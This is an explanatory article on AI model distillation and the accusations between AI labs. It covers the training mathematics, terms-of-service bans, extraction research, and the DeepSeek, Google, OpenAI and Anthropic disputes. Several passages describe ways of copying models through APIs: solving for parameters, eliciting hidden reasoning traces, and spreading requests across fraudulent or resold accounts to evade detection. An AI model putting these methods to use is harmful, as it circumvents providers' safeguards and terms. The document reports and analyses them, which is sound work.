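# Accusations of Model Copying Between AI Labs and the Policy Response

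## How one AI model is trained on another's answers, and why labs forbid it

Distillation trains one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Large AI developers routinely use the method on their own models, but its use on other companies' models is disputed. Since January 2025, American AI companies, chiefly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), have accused competitors, most of them Chinese, of collecting their models' answers in bulk to train rival models. The US government made the same accusation in September 2026. The accusing companies compete with the accused and hold most of the evidence.

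A large language model, the kind of AI behind these products, writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. A developer with a passable model can improve it by training it to imitate good answers. The developer can pay experts to write these answers, which is slow, or get them from a stronger model in seconds.

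### From prompt to training record

The developer starts by choosing prompts, which largely determine what the student learns. Ten thousand programming questions, for example, will improve its programming but do little for its French. A script then sends the prompts to the teacher, usually through an API, the paid interface through which software sends requests to a model. Labs report the size of a copying campaign in exchanges, each made up of one request and its reply. Next, the developer removes refusals, duplicates, incomplete replies and, where there is a way to check, wrong answers. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the student, which means continuing an existing model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case the remaining prompts and replies.

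For example, the developer sends the prompt "Pens cost £2 for three. What do 12 pens cost?" four times. Three replies give the correct answer, £8, with the working. The fourth multiplies 12 by £2 and gives £24. The developer knows the right answer, so a script discards the fourth reply, and it drops one of the other three as a near-duplicate. Each of the two remaining replies becomes a training record, which is a line in a file. The line has an input field containing the question and a target field containing the reply: "12 pens make 4 packs. 4 × £2 = £8."

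During fine-tuning, the student model processes the question, and the training program checks what probability the student assigned to each token of the target answer. The program then adjusts the student's parameters to make those tokens more probable. After training on many thousands of such records, the student will tend to answer a new question about boxes of pencils by counting the boxes and multiplying. The records don't have to identify the model that wrote the target answers.

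### Matching probabilities and matching text

Distillation originally used much more than the teacher model's text. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They were working at Google, where the most accurate models were too slow and expensive to serve to many users. They wanted to transfer what a large model had learned to a small one, and because they owned the large model, they could read every probability it produced.

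Those probabilities hold information that the final answer lacks. An image classifier shown a BMW will give a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two tells the student something about what resembles what. To make such small numbers count in training, Hinton and colleagues softened them with a setting called temperature, T:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

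Here z_i is the raw score the teacher gives to option i and q_i the resulting probability. With two options scored 5 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.01, while a temperature of 5 gives 0.73 and 0.27. The student, run at the same temperature, produces its own probabilities p_i, and training reduces the loss

L_soft = −Σ_i q_i log p_i

which is at its lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, this quantity splits into the teacher's own entropy, which training cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Lowering the loss therefore means closing that gap and nothing else. Where the correct answers were known, Hinton and colleagues got better results by adding a second, more lightly weighted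 term that rewarded the student for getting them right. They multiplied the soft term by T², because raising the temperature otherwise shrinks its influence.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, the researchers' large network made 67 test errors, while a smaller one trained alone made 146. When trained to match the large network's softened probabilities, the smaller one made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the small network trained alone had none of the usual protection against overfitting. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images, so it learned about threes only through the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits. After they corrected a single setting that made the small network too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the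 threes in the test, though they tuned that setting on the test set. In speech recognition, averaging the predictions of ten models improved accuracy, and a single model trained on those averaged predictions achieved more than 80% of that improvement.

Text is a long series of such choices, one per token. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked on machine translation and set out two ways of carrying the idea over. The first matches the teacher's probabilities at every position t in the text:

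L_word = −Σ_t Σ_w q(w | x, y_<t) log p(w | x, y_<t)

where x is the prompt, y_<t the text so far, and w runs over the whole vocabulary. The second aims to match the teacher over complete sentences. Done exactly, that would mean summing over every possible sentence, a number that grows exponentially with length. So Kim and Rush had the teacher write out one high-probability translation for each source sentence and trained the student on the result as if a person had written it:

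L_text = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

This formula omits the teacher's probabilities q and uses only the text y, which is usually all an API returns, though some APIs have also given probabilities for the few most likely tokens. Matching every probability is also simplest when teacher and student divide text into the same tokens, which two companies' models seldom do. Outsiders therefore nearly always use L_text. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, notes that this form can count as data augmentation, the ordinary practice of adding artificial examples to a training set.

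The pen example shows what the outsider loses. Suppose the reply has reached "12 pens make" and only three tokens could come next. The probabilities below are invented. The last two columns show which way and how strongly one training step pushes the student's score for each token.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push when matching probabilities | Push when the text reads "4" |
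|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.25 | +0.45 | +0.75 |
| four | 0.28 | 0.25 | +0.03 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.50 | −0.48 | −0.50 |

Both methods lower the student's mistakenly high probability for "3". Training on text alone also lowers its probability for "four", even though the teacher rated that a good continuation. Over many sampled replies this error averages out, because "four" appears in about 28 of every 100 and the average adjustment equals the one in the fourth column. Text can therefore convey the same preferences as probabilities, but it takes many more exchanges, which is one reason a distiller wants so many.

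### Reasoning traces, grades and tasks

Along with its final answer, a teacher can supply a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step working a model writes before that answer. The pen record contains a very short one. If the developer had kept only "£8", the student would have had a couple of tokens to learn from and no hint of the method. A hard mathematics problem may have a one-number answer and a trace thousands of tokens long, and under L_text every token in the trace is a training target. A developer who cannot see the teacher's internal working can still ask for a step-by-step explanation in the reply.

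Grading is used in a different kind of training, called reinforcement learning. The student answers the same question several times, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely to raise the average score. A short program can score arithmetic but not an essay or a legal summary, so the developer may have the teacher score those answers from 1 to 10 using a marking scheme. The student then trains on its own answers and the teacher's scores, not on text the teacher wrote.

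The teacher model can also write the exercises. Training a student model to program takes thousands of tasks, each with tests that a correct solution must pass, and good tasks are scarce. The developer can use the teacher to generate both the tasks and the tests, check that the tests run, and then train the student on its own attempts. This method doesn't require the teacher's solutions.

### How this differs from stealing a model

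These distillation methods copy part of the teacher's mapping from inputs to outputs, not its parameters. Hinton and colleagues observed that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its parameter values, and proposed thinking of it as this mapping instead. The student has its own parameters and may differ from the teacher in size and internal design. Its developer still has to provide a base model and the computing power to train it.

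Someone who steals a model's parameter file, by breaking into a server or with an employee's help, has the whole model at once and can run it on suitable hardware without training anything. Someone who distills the model gets an imperfect version of whatever abilities their prompts drew out. The evidence also differs, because a stolen file has exactly the same parameters as the original, while a distilled model may share none of them. Security researchers use a broader term, model extraction, for recovering either a model's abilities or some of its actual parameters by querying it, and this term can make distillation sound as serious as stealing the file.

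### Accepted uses

The accusers accept that distillation itself is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese labs, calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and gives the most common case, a lab that distils its own large model into smaller, cheaper ones for its customers. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to found, gives another legitimate use, in which a developer authorises distillation to adapt a model to a specialised field such as the life sciences. Academic researchers use the technique too. Even the US security agencies' advisory against Chinese companies calls it a "legitimate and useful technique in AI research", according to Kobie's *What is AI distillation?* (2026).

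The mathematics is the same in all these cases. They differ from unauthorised distillation, which accusers also call adversarial, illicit or malicious, in that the teacher model's owner has given permission.

### What the terms of service forbid

Each provider sets the limits of that permission in its customer terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals using ChatGPT, forbid them to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". They separately forbid extracting output automatically or by program. Businesses and API developers accept a different agreement. In the May 2025 version, which a newer one replaced on 1 January 2026, OpenAI likewise banned using output to develop models that compete with its "products and services", but allowed two exceptions. Customers could use output to train models meant mainly to classify or organise data, provided they did not distribute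 or sell those models, and to fine-tune OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own service. Another clause covered reverse engineering, which the agreement defined to include "model extraction or stealing attacks".

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are broader. They forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless the company approves, and from helping anyone else to try. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits tools for sentiment analysis, categorising content, summarising, extracting information, searching and spotting anomalies. It prohibits general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation. It also prohibits "Using Outputs as training targets for models", with no qualification, which conflicts with the permitted uses because training a sentiment classifier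 on Claude's labels uses outputs as training targets. Summarising tools are permitted too, but they write free text, which is close to the prohibited open-ended generation.

Google has two layers of rules. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) bar developers from using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services" and from trying to extract or replicate its components, including parameter weights. In its general terms, effective 30 July 2026, Google (2026) also prohibits "using AI-generated content from our services to develop machine learning models", with no mention of competition. Read literally, that would bar a hobbyist from training a spam filter on Gemini's replies. A service's own terms override the general terms where the two conflict, but a lawyer could argue either that the narrow ban conflicts with the wide one or that both apply.

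None of the three companies claims to own the replies. OpenAI and Anthropic assign their rights in the output to the customer, and Google says it "won't claim ownership". A customer can therefore own a reply and still have promised not to train a rival model on it. That promise is a term of a contract, and breaking it may or may not also violate other laws.

Anthropic gives both a safety reason and a commercial reason for the rule. It says that a model trained on Claude's outputs will not come with Claude's safeguards, and that it cannot monitor how anyone uses such a model. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that malicious actors could reproduce a model's capabilities without its protections. Commercially, Anthropic objects that customers who train competitors on Claude are using its investment against it. Both concerns may well be sincere, but the bans on competing models follow the commercial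 one. The terms forbid a rival from distilling Claude into a chatbot, even a safe one, but allow a customer to train an extraction tool that has no safeguards.

This is also why the bans apply even to customers who commit no fraud. Many of the accusations involve fraudulent accounts or proxy resellers, which sell on access to a model, often to users the provider does not serve. Other clauses already cover that conduct. Google's general terms separately list fake accounts and hiding one's identity, OpenAI's business agreement prohibited trading in API keys, and Anthropic's terms restrict both resale and the countries a customer may connect from. The competition clauses instead restrict what a customer does with the answers, and because they use the words "developing" or "building", they plausibly cover grading and task-writing as well as imitation. A company in Ohio that signs up under its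 own name, pays every invoice and trains a general-purpose chatbot on Claude's replies without Anthropic's approval has broken the terms, even though it has deceived nobody.

The scope of the clauses depends on the word "compete". OpenAI's 2025 business agreement defined dozens of terms, from "Batch" to "Venue", but did not define that one. As a provider adds products, more of its customers' models compete with something it sells, even if the contract stays the same. The provider also makes the first decision about whether a customer has broken the rules. Anthropic may suspend a customer it "reasonably believes" is in breach, and its terms exclude liability for the customer's losses in the meantime.

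## Before 2026: early extraction research and the charge against DeepSeek

Nearly a decade before AI companies began accusing one another of copying models, researchers showed that a paying customer could copy one. By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the smaller firm BigML were selling machine learning through APIs. A business uploaded its data, the service trained a model on it, and on some services the business could charge other people for each prediction. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked whether someone paying for predictions could work out the model and stop paying.

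### Copying through an API, 2016 to 2024

These models were tiny by today's standards, and most of the services returned a precise confidence value with every answer. That made some of them easy to copy. A logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no questions, turns its inputs x into a confidence f:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

The weights w and the constant β are the secret parameters. Rearranging gives

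log(f / (1 − f)) = w·x + β

so every query yields one linear equation, and a model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns. Take an invented loan model with two inputs, income and debt. The attacker sets both to 0 and gets a confidence of 0.27, which makes β about −1. Setting only income to 1 gives 0.73, so the weight on income is about 2. Setting only debt to 1 gives 0.047, so the weight on debt is about −2. After three queries the attacker has the whole model.

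Tramèr and colleagues copied a model trained on images of digits from Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. They needed a different method for decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions. The largest tree they copied from BigML took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. All these copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At the minimum price Google then set for predictions, 4,013 queries would have cost about $2. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, so they did not copy anyone else's model. They also tested withholding the confidence values as a defence. Some attacks then needed up to 100 times as many queries, but still produced copies that matched the original on more than 99% of inputs.

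Nobody can solve for the billions of parameters in a large language model this way, so most later work copied behaviour instead. The best-known early example is Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to produce more in the same style, which gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the examples, which took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100.

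Five of the student authors compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and OpenAI's model won 89. The result surprised the researchers, who cautioned that the test was small. They barred commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known AI safety researcher, saw the low price as a threat to companies like OpenAI.

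The near-tie probably overstated Alpaca's ability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that imitation improved a model's style, persona and instruction following, but did much less for its factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble seeing the difference. Alpaca had already shown how that could happen. Its text was well written, but it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma had replaced that city as capital in 1974.

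Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its lead by training a powerful base model, since imitators could not cheaply acquire one. But they added that if two groups had equally good base models, either could easily mimic the behaviour of the other's finished product without paying people to write examples. The later disputes are closer to this second case, because the accused companies train large base models of their own.

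A year later, researchers extracted some actual parameters from commercial language models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) targeted the last layer, where the arithmetic is again linear. To score the possible next tokens, a language model summarises the text so far as a list of h numbers and multiplies that list by a large matrix. There may be tens of thousands of scores, but they all derive from those h numbers. An attacker who collects the scores for enough prompts can therefore find h by counting the independent patterns in them, and can reconstruct the matrix up to certain transformations that leave the outputs unchanged.

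For under $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered this matrix for two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and learned that h was 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also found h for the more widely used gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. The attack exposed confidential information, but only one layer, which wasn't enough to run a copy of the model. Collecting a model's answers was still the practical way to build a competing chatbot.

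### The charge of January 2025

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, released a large model called V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Anyone could download R1's parameters. By DeepSeek's own measurements, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. Investors sold technology stocks heavily because DeepSeek appeared to have done this very cheaply.

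On 29 January the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. OpenAI declined to give details, according to investingLive's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model to train* (2025). OpenAI's public statement, quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), was more cautious than most of the headlines. It said the company knew that groups in China were trying to replicate American models by distillation and other methods, and was "aware of and reviewing" indications that DeepSeek may have done so. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was less guarded and said that OpenAI had evidence of distillation, according to Nolan's *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (2025). Sacks was referring to OpenAI's own evidence, so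 his remarks are not a second source.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, made the most specific allegation. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had detected large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024, and that Microsoft believed the accounts were linked to DeepSeek. Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating. Data Center Dynamics repeated the report in *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative* and noted that OpenAI had provided no proof.

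The timing fits, since DeepSeek was finishing V3 and R1 around then. But proving the charge also requires showing that the accounts collected answers in bulk, that DeepSeek controlled the accounts, and that the answers went into training. The Microsoft report covered the bulk collection, but it presented DeepSeek's control of the accounts only as Microsoft's belief. It did not establish what happened to the data afterwards.

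OpenAI also did not publish the number of exchanges or any sample prompts, which would have helped distinguish copying from benchmarking. AI companies routinely send rivals' models large batches of questions to compare scores. DeepSeek's published comparisons include a score for OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME 2024 that is based on 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, or 1,920 replies. A few thousand competition problems would look like benchmarking, but several hundred thousand requests for worked solutions would be much harder to explain that way. OpenAI raised the accusation again in a February 2026 memo.

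### The House committee's report

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), a bipartisan committee of the US Congress, published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report on DeepSeek as a national security threat. The committee found it "highly likely that DeepSeek used unlawful model distillation techniques" to steal from leading US models. It also found that DeepSeek passed Americans' data to China and manipulated answers to suit the party, and that its model appeared to run on advanced American chips.

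Descriptions of the committee's finding did not always keep the qualifier "highly likely". The Republican chairman's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated without qualification that DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully" obtained. The senior Democrat's version, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), kept the word "likely". A year later Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, testified to the same committee that the committee's report had found R1 was probably copied "from OpenAI models", although the one-line finding names neither R1 nor OpenAI. The charge of unlawfulness also went further than press reports in January 2025, which had described a breach of OpenAI's terms of service.

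It is also unclear how independent the committee's finding was of OpenAI, the original accuser. Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* mentions an unnamed American AI executive who told the committee that China was only three months behind. Gizmodo, in *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat*, reported that OpenAI had influenced the committee's report. Gizmodo also found OpenAI's complaint ironic, because OpenAI had itself taken material from across the web without permission. OpenAI's conduct may affect how much sympathy it deserves, but it isn't evidence about whether DeepSeek did what OpenAI alleged.

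### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek answered the charge in detail on 17 September 2025, when the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), along with the referees' exchanges with the company. In those exchanges, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model, like most others, was trained on text from the web, including whatever AI-written text was already there.

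The paper gives an alternative explanation of where R1's reasoning came from. DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, with no worked examples to imitate. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each answer a reward r, mainly for being correct, and the training then used

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

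to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage answer i. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model learns from its own successes and no teacher's text enters the calculation. Over the course of training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

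R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 with further training stages that did use written examples. DeepSeek's supplement to the Nature paper (2025) describes where the material for each stage came from.

| Stage | Material | Origin, by DeepSeek's account |
|---|---|---|
| Training V3's base model | 14.8 trillion tokens | Web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data |
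| First fine-tuning of R1 | Thousands of worked solutions | R1-Zero's correct answers, rewritten with help from annotators and DeepSeek-V3 |
| Second fine-tuning, reasoning | About 600,000 examples | Correct answers from a partly trained R1 |
| Second fine-tuning, other tasks | About 200,000 examples | Partly reused from V3's own fine-tuning data |

This denial is fairly complete for reasoning but less complete for the last row. The supplement's passage on those 200,000 examples, which cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, does not state who or what wrote the original V3 answers. DeepSeek's statement to the referees concerned reasoning examples, so it does not settle this either. DeepSeek's other explicit denial is narrower. The company wrote that it "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" during the cooldown phase of pre-training, the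 final stretch of the base model's training.

DeepSeek also offered an experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model. DeepSeek reasoned that a model from before o1 could not have picked up o1's reasoning from the web. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. So reinforcement learning can produce a good deal of reasoning ability without any text from o1. The experiment does not rule out help from earlier OpenAI models, whose step-by-step solutions had been circulating since at least 2023. The model also scored well below R1's 79.8%, although R1 is far larger.

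Outside experts mostly found the reply credible. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reviewed the paper for Nature. He told the journal's news team that he couldn't be 100% sure R1 hadn't trained on OpenAI's examples, but that other labs' attempts to replicate the recipe suggested DeepSeek would not have needed them. Even if DeepSeek didn't need the examples, it could still have used them. DeepSeek released only samples of its training data, so no referee could check the full set. US agencies later made their own claims about how DeepSeek trained R1.

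Another result in the supplement shows why a lab might still be tempted to train on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, on R1's outputs, and it solved 72.6% of AIME 2024 problems. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone solved 47.0%. The 2023 finding that imitation does little for problem solving evidently does not extend to long reasoning traces from a strong teacher. The comparison makes OpenAI's suspicion technically reasonable, but it cannot show how DeepSeek made R1, because DeepSeek owned the teacher and R1 is about 20 times larger than these models.

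### Why accidental copying looks like deliberate copying

In the most contested part of its reply, DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages it had crawled contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which its base model may have acquired knowledge "indirectly". Reuters, in a report carried by The Sun Malaysia, said that DeepSeek called this incidental and that OpenAI did not immediately respond.

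The explanation is plausible because people had been posting ChatGPT's answers on forums, blogs and code-sharing sites for two years by the time V3 appeared. Some researchers had published them in bulk. The Alpaca team released its data, so a developer could get 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model without sending OpenAI any requests.

It also means that R1 could have benefited from OpenAI's models even if DeepSeek's account of R1 is accurate. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that the model already produces sometimes. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. DeepSeek's early trials on two smaller models produced no meaningful gains on AIME, and it says V3 made plausible attempts to build on because its training data included reasoning. Some of that reasoning may well have come from OpenAI's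 models, but nobody has published an estimate of how much it contributed.

An outsider examining the finished model can hardly distinguish this from deliberate collection. A worked solution has the same effect on a student model's parameters whether a crawler found it on a forum or a script bought it through an API. Some habits that look like proof of copying are therefore weak evidence. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of models whose developers harvested OpenAI's answers sometimes introduce themselves as ChatGPT, and that 60% of models whose developers only crawled the web do too. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should, on seeing the habit, raise the probability of harvesting only from 50% to 60%.

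Intent is also a matter of degree. A developer cleaning up web data will usually keep pages that explain things clearly, step by step. Chatbots write many of these pages, and the developer may knowingly leave them in. Another developer might download a public collection of ChatGPT answers and fine-tune on it, which is deliberate but involves no suspicious accounts. DeepSeek's phrase "did not intentionally include" rules out the second case, at least for the stage it refers to, but is harder to apply to the first.

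Private records could do much more to settle the question. OpenAI and Microsoft held the logs, which can show who requested which answers and how many, while DeepSeek held the training files, which can show whether those answers were used in training.

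## February 2026: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish their accusations

Google and OpenAI published some findings from their own logs on February 12, 2026, and Anthropic did the same on February 23. Google named no company. OpenAI accused employees of DeepSeek. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and gave a count of exchanges for each.

### Google's unnamed senders and OpenAI's memo

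Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is mostly about hackers, but it opens with attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. Its one detailed case involves more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning traces. Google usually shows users only a summary of a trace, and the senders wanted all of it. They also told Gemini to keep its "thinking content" in the same language as the user's question. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone hoped to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It added that its systems had recognised the campaign in real time and protected the traces. The senders may therefore have got little of what they wanted, despite the number of prompts.

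The language instruction alone is weak evidence, because a developer building a homework helper for Turkish pupils might ask for the same thing. Google's inference depends on the range and number of the questions, but Google did not publish them.

Google blamed private companies "all over the world" and researchers, and in a summary for its company blog Google (2026) called such extraction "a type of corporate espionage". It did not single out China, but Mahmood told the House committee in April that Google was among the American companies accusing Chinese ones. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, likewise attributed the attacks in all three disclosures to Chinese firms. Helen Toner leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. She also told the senators that academics' use of distillation is largely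 seen as legitimate if they are not building a commercial competitor, a distinction Google did not make.

OpenAI sent its memo to the House Select Committee, which had already found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek was guilty. The memo went further than OpenAI's January 2025 statements by linking the activity to DeepSeek employees. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that OpenAI said it had observed "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" finding ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. OpenAI also wrote that it knew DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation".

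That last claim is the strongest in the memo and the hardest to check. A program that sends requests runs on the sender's computers, so OpenAI's logs do not cover it. OpenAI could infer from regular, rapid requests that a script was sending them, but not how the sender meant to use the replies. It would need other evidence to establish that, such as code that an employee had posted publicly.

Bloomberg's reporters also read the memo, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* carries their account. In it, OpenAI's internal review only "suggests" the link to DeepSeek's employees. OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers and traced distillation largely to China and occasionally to Russia. The article gives no figures for accounts or exchanges. OpenAI was even vaguer about other organisations. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI,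 Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), it wrote that Chinese AI providers and university labs were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for creating competitors through distillation, a description that would also fit a great deal of ordinary use.

The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called the conduct part of a party playbook to "steal, copy, and kill" and treated it as settled that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

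### Anthropic's 16 million exchanges

Anthropic published far more detail. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to the three companies with "high confidence". The shares below are percentages of 16.55 million, the sum of its three minimum figures.

| Company | Exchanges reported by Anthropic | Share of total | What the prompts sought |
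|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Programming by agents, and the use and coordination of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning on varied tasks, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries |

An agent here is a model that carries out a task with many steps by itself, for instance by opening files, running a program and correcting the errors. Anthropic considered this ability Claude's most distinctive strength, and nearly all of the reported traffic was aimed at copying it.

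DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported, but Anthropic listed it first. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert attributed this to DeepSeek's fame. He guessed that a small team had been experimenting without most of the company knowing, and thought DeepSeek's 150,000 samples would make a negligible difference to its next model. DeepSeek's published test of GPT-4o on one mathematics competition took 1,920 replies, so 150,000 would cover about 78 tests of that size. MiniMax's 13 million would cover nearly 6,800, far more than an evaluation team would need.

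The content of DeepSeek's prompts is more incriminating than their number. Some gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it, step by step, which yields training material even when Claude's actual reasoning is hidden. Others had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, as a developer might for reinforcement learning. A third group asked Claude to rewrite questions about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism so that they would be safe under Chinese censorship. Anthropic thought DeepSeek "likely" wanted the rewritten questions to train its models to steer away from such subjects. They could also have been used to test a filter.

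Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, used hundreds of accounts of several types, and Anthropic found that this variety made the accounts harder to recognise as one operation. Moonshot later used more targeted prompts to try to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was allegedly training.

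### Proxy resellers

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, citing national security. Chinese users can still get access through proxy resellers, which spread customers' requests over a large number of accounts they control and pass back the replies. When the provider bans an account, another replaces it. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, across its own API and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude.

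The same network mixed distillation traffic with other customers' unrelated requests, which makes the figure of 24,000 accounts hard to interpret. Anthropic did not state whether that network's accounts make up most of the 24,000, or how it separated the labs' exchanges from those of the network's other customers. The accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily produce. Because an individual account need not look suspicious, Anthropic had to show that the accounts were linked.

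A reseller also handles every prompt and reply in transit and could keep copies. A lab might then buy a collection of Claude's answers without sending Claude a single request, and Anthropic's logs would show only requests from the reseller's customers. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes resellers as key enablers and argues that no single company can deal with them. A banned reseller can move its customers to another provider's model, so each provider sees only part of the trade.

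### From account records to a company's name

A provider that uses evidence from accounts to accuse a company of distillation has to show that many accounts act together, that the company is behind them, and that the company trained a model on the replies. Anthropic listed several kinds of evidence, most of which bear on only one of these points.

Every request comes with a network address. If two hundred accounts connect from one small group of addresses, somebody is probably running them together, and if an address belongs to a company's office, the company is an obvious suspect. But thousands of strangers can share the address of a cloud server or a privacy service, and a reseller's customers all appear to connect from the reseller's machines. Anthropic cited "IP address correlation" but did not publish any addresses or say whether they led to a lab or an intermediary.

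Payment records can show that one person or firm paid for many accounts, and timing can show that one program was directing them. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic reported shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing, which suggested "load balancing". Load balancing means dividing work among accounts so that none hits its limit or attracts attention. It is also ordinary engineering, and a reseller would do it for all its customers. Anthropic withheld the payment details, the number of accounts that shared them and the timing data.

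Three such clues look stronger together than they may be. Investigators can combine them by multiplying:

odds after = odds before × R₁ × R₂ × R₃

Each R is the probability of seeing a clue if a lab controls the accounts, divided by its probability if no lab does. In an invented example, the odds of lab control start at 1 to 100, and a shared address, a shared card and matched timing are each ten times more likely if one lab runs the accounts than if unrelated customers do. Together, the three clues multiply the odds by 1,000, to 10 to 1 in favour of a lab. But if the real alternative is a reseller serving many small customers, it would produce all three clues just as reliably as a lab. Each R would then be about 1, and the odds would stay at 1 to 100 even with more clues of the same sort.

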